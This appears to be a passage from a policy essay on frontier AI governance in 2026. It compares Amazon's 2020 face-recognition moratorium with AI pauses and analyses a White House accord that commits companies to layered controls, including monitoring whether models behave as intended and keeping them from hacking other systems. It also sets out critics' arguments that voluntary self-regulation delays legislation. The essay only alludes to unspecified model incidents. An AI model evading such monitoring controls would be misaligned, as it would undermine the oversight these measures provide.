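On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition, its face-recognition product, for one year. It said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Researchers had found that Rekognition and other such products made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. IBM had just announced that it was leaving the face-recognition business, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology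 to US police departments until there was a national law.

The House of Representatives passed a policing bill with some limits on face recognition, but the Senate did not. In May 2021, shortly before its one-year halt was due to end, Amazon extended it until further notice. Maine passed a strict law on government use of face recognition that summer, and several cities had bans, but police in most of the country could still buy similar products from companies such as Clearview AI.

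Amazon's halt gave Congress time to legislate but little reason to do so. Police contracts were a very small part of Amazon's business, so the company could extend the halt indefinitely, and legislators lost nothing by missing the date. The two groups of biologists, by contrast, wanted to return to their main work, and the agencies they were waiting for already controlled research funding. No agency had similar control over police purchases of face recognition from private companies.

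Frontier AI developers depend on their product much more than Amazon depended on Rekognition, so a long pause would give them a strong reason to press for rules. But like Amazon, they would have to wait for Congress to act. They also compete more fiercely than the Asilomar biologists did. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from getting ahead of knowledge of the risks, but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals sometimes can. None of the AI pauses of 2026 was set to end when Congress passed a law, so none put the direct pressure on legislators that Microsoft attempted.

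### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

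1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

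Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the accord's text. The first layer directly addresses that summer's incidents and, unlike a release pause, covers models still in training. But none of the layers requires a company to stop training or hold back a model if the controls fail. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Until they have those standards, each can choose its own auditor and methods, because the accord, as Business Standard notes, provides for no government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

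The signatories face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also spoke of naming about ten people to a committee to oversee the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own.

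In some ways, this is the kind of programme that could weaken demand for a law. It commits the companies to fairly little, since they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. It also covers most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra's team found the strongest effect when a whole industry joined. However, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

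The accord could also create the smoke screen that King and Lenox described. Anthropic had given METR's staff wide access to its systems, or was about to, while xAI had been slow even to publish a safety framework. Both can now tell customers and legislators that they signed the same commitment. Outsiders could distinguish them only if the auditors published their findings, which the accord does not require.

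Some officials already treated the accord as a substitute for law. Hours before the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to an earlier Associated Press report. After the signing, his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

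The accord's text allows Amodei's reading. The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." That sets no date and commits nobody to support a bill, but it may still help legislators. The FRONTIER Act would also require outside checks, which six chief executives or presidents have now described in writing as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". Their companies would find it awkward to tell Congress that audits are impractical, although they could still object to penalties, publishing the results or letting officials choose the auditor.

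So far there is little sign that the accord has satisfied the public. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that voters showed they were unhappy about AI in the midterm elections five weeks later, and that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Many voters were worried about jobs and data centres, which the four layers do not address. Demand for a law might also have been even stronger without the accord.

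### Ramos's charge and Amodei's answer

Some critics think companies call for restraint to avoid regulation. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, welcomed Amodei's September call to slow down. But she wrote that his proposals could be self-serving, "an effort to preempt government regulation" as pressure grew in Congress and among the public. She asked who would choose the embedded evaluators and why an industry-run body should decide how much risk everyone else must accept. She wanted the government itself to call for a slowdown and use the time to build an independent regulator with enough expertise to test frontier models.

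In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, makes a similar argument from experience with social media. She writes that Meta began overseeing itself around 2018, apparently to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products harmed children and teenagers. Khan also objects that executives talk as if no law applied to them, even though prosecutors and injured people can already use laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection. If she is right, a voluntary accord could delay enforcement of existing laws as well as passage of new ones.

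In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei's September essay gave the critics some grounds for suspicion, because he wanted companies to begin setting standards together before Congress acted. He argued that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. But he wrote that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he wrote more bluntly, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

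His record on legislation supports him better than the statement does. He publicly fought the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI when no federal law would have replaced their rules. His November proposal also leaves room for stricter state laws and for lawsuits. A company trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to take those positions. But we can't infer from them what the other signatories want. Zuckerberg and Huang had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

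Even a company's sincere restraint can delay a law, because legislators may feel less urgency to pass one. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Common Dreams reported. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could introduce a bill that makes the accord's four layers compulsory, with penalties. If any signatory lobbied against such a bill, Ramos's suspicion would have much stronger support than it has now.
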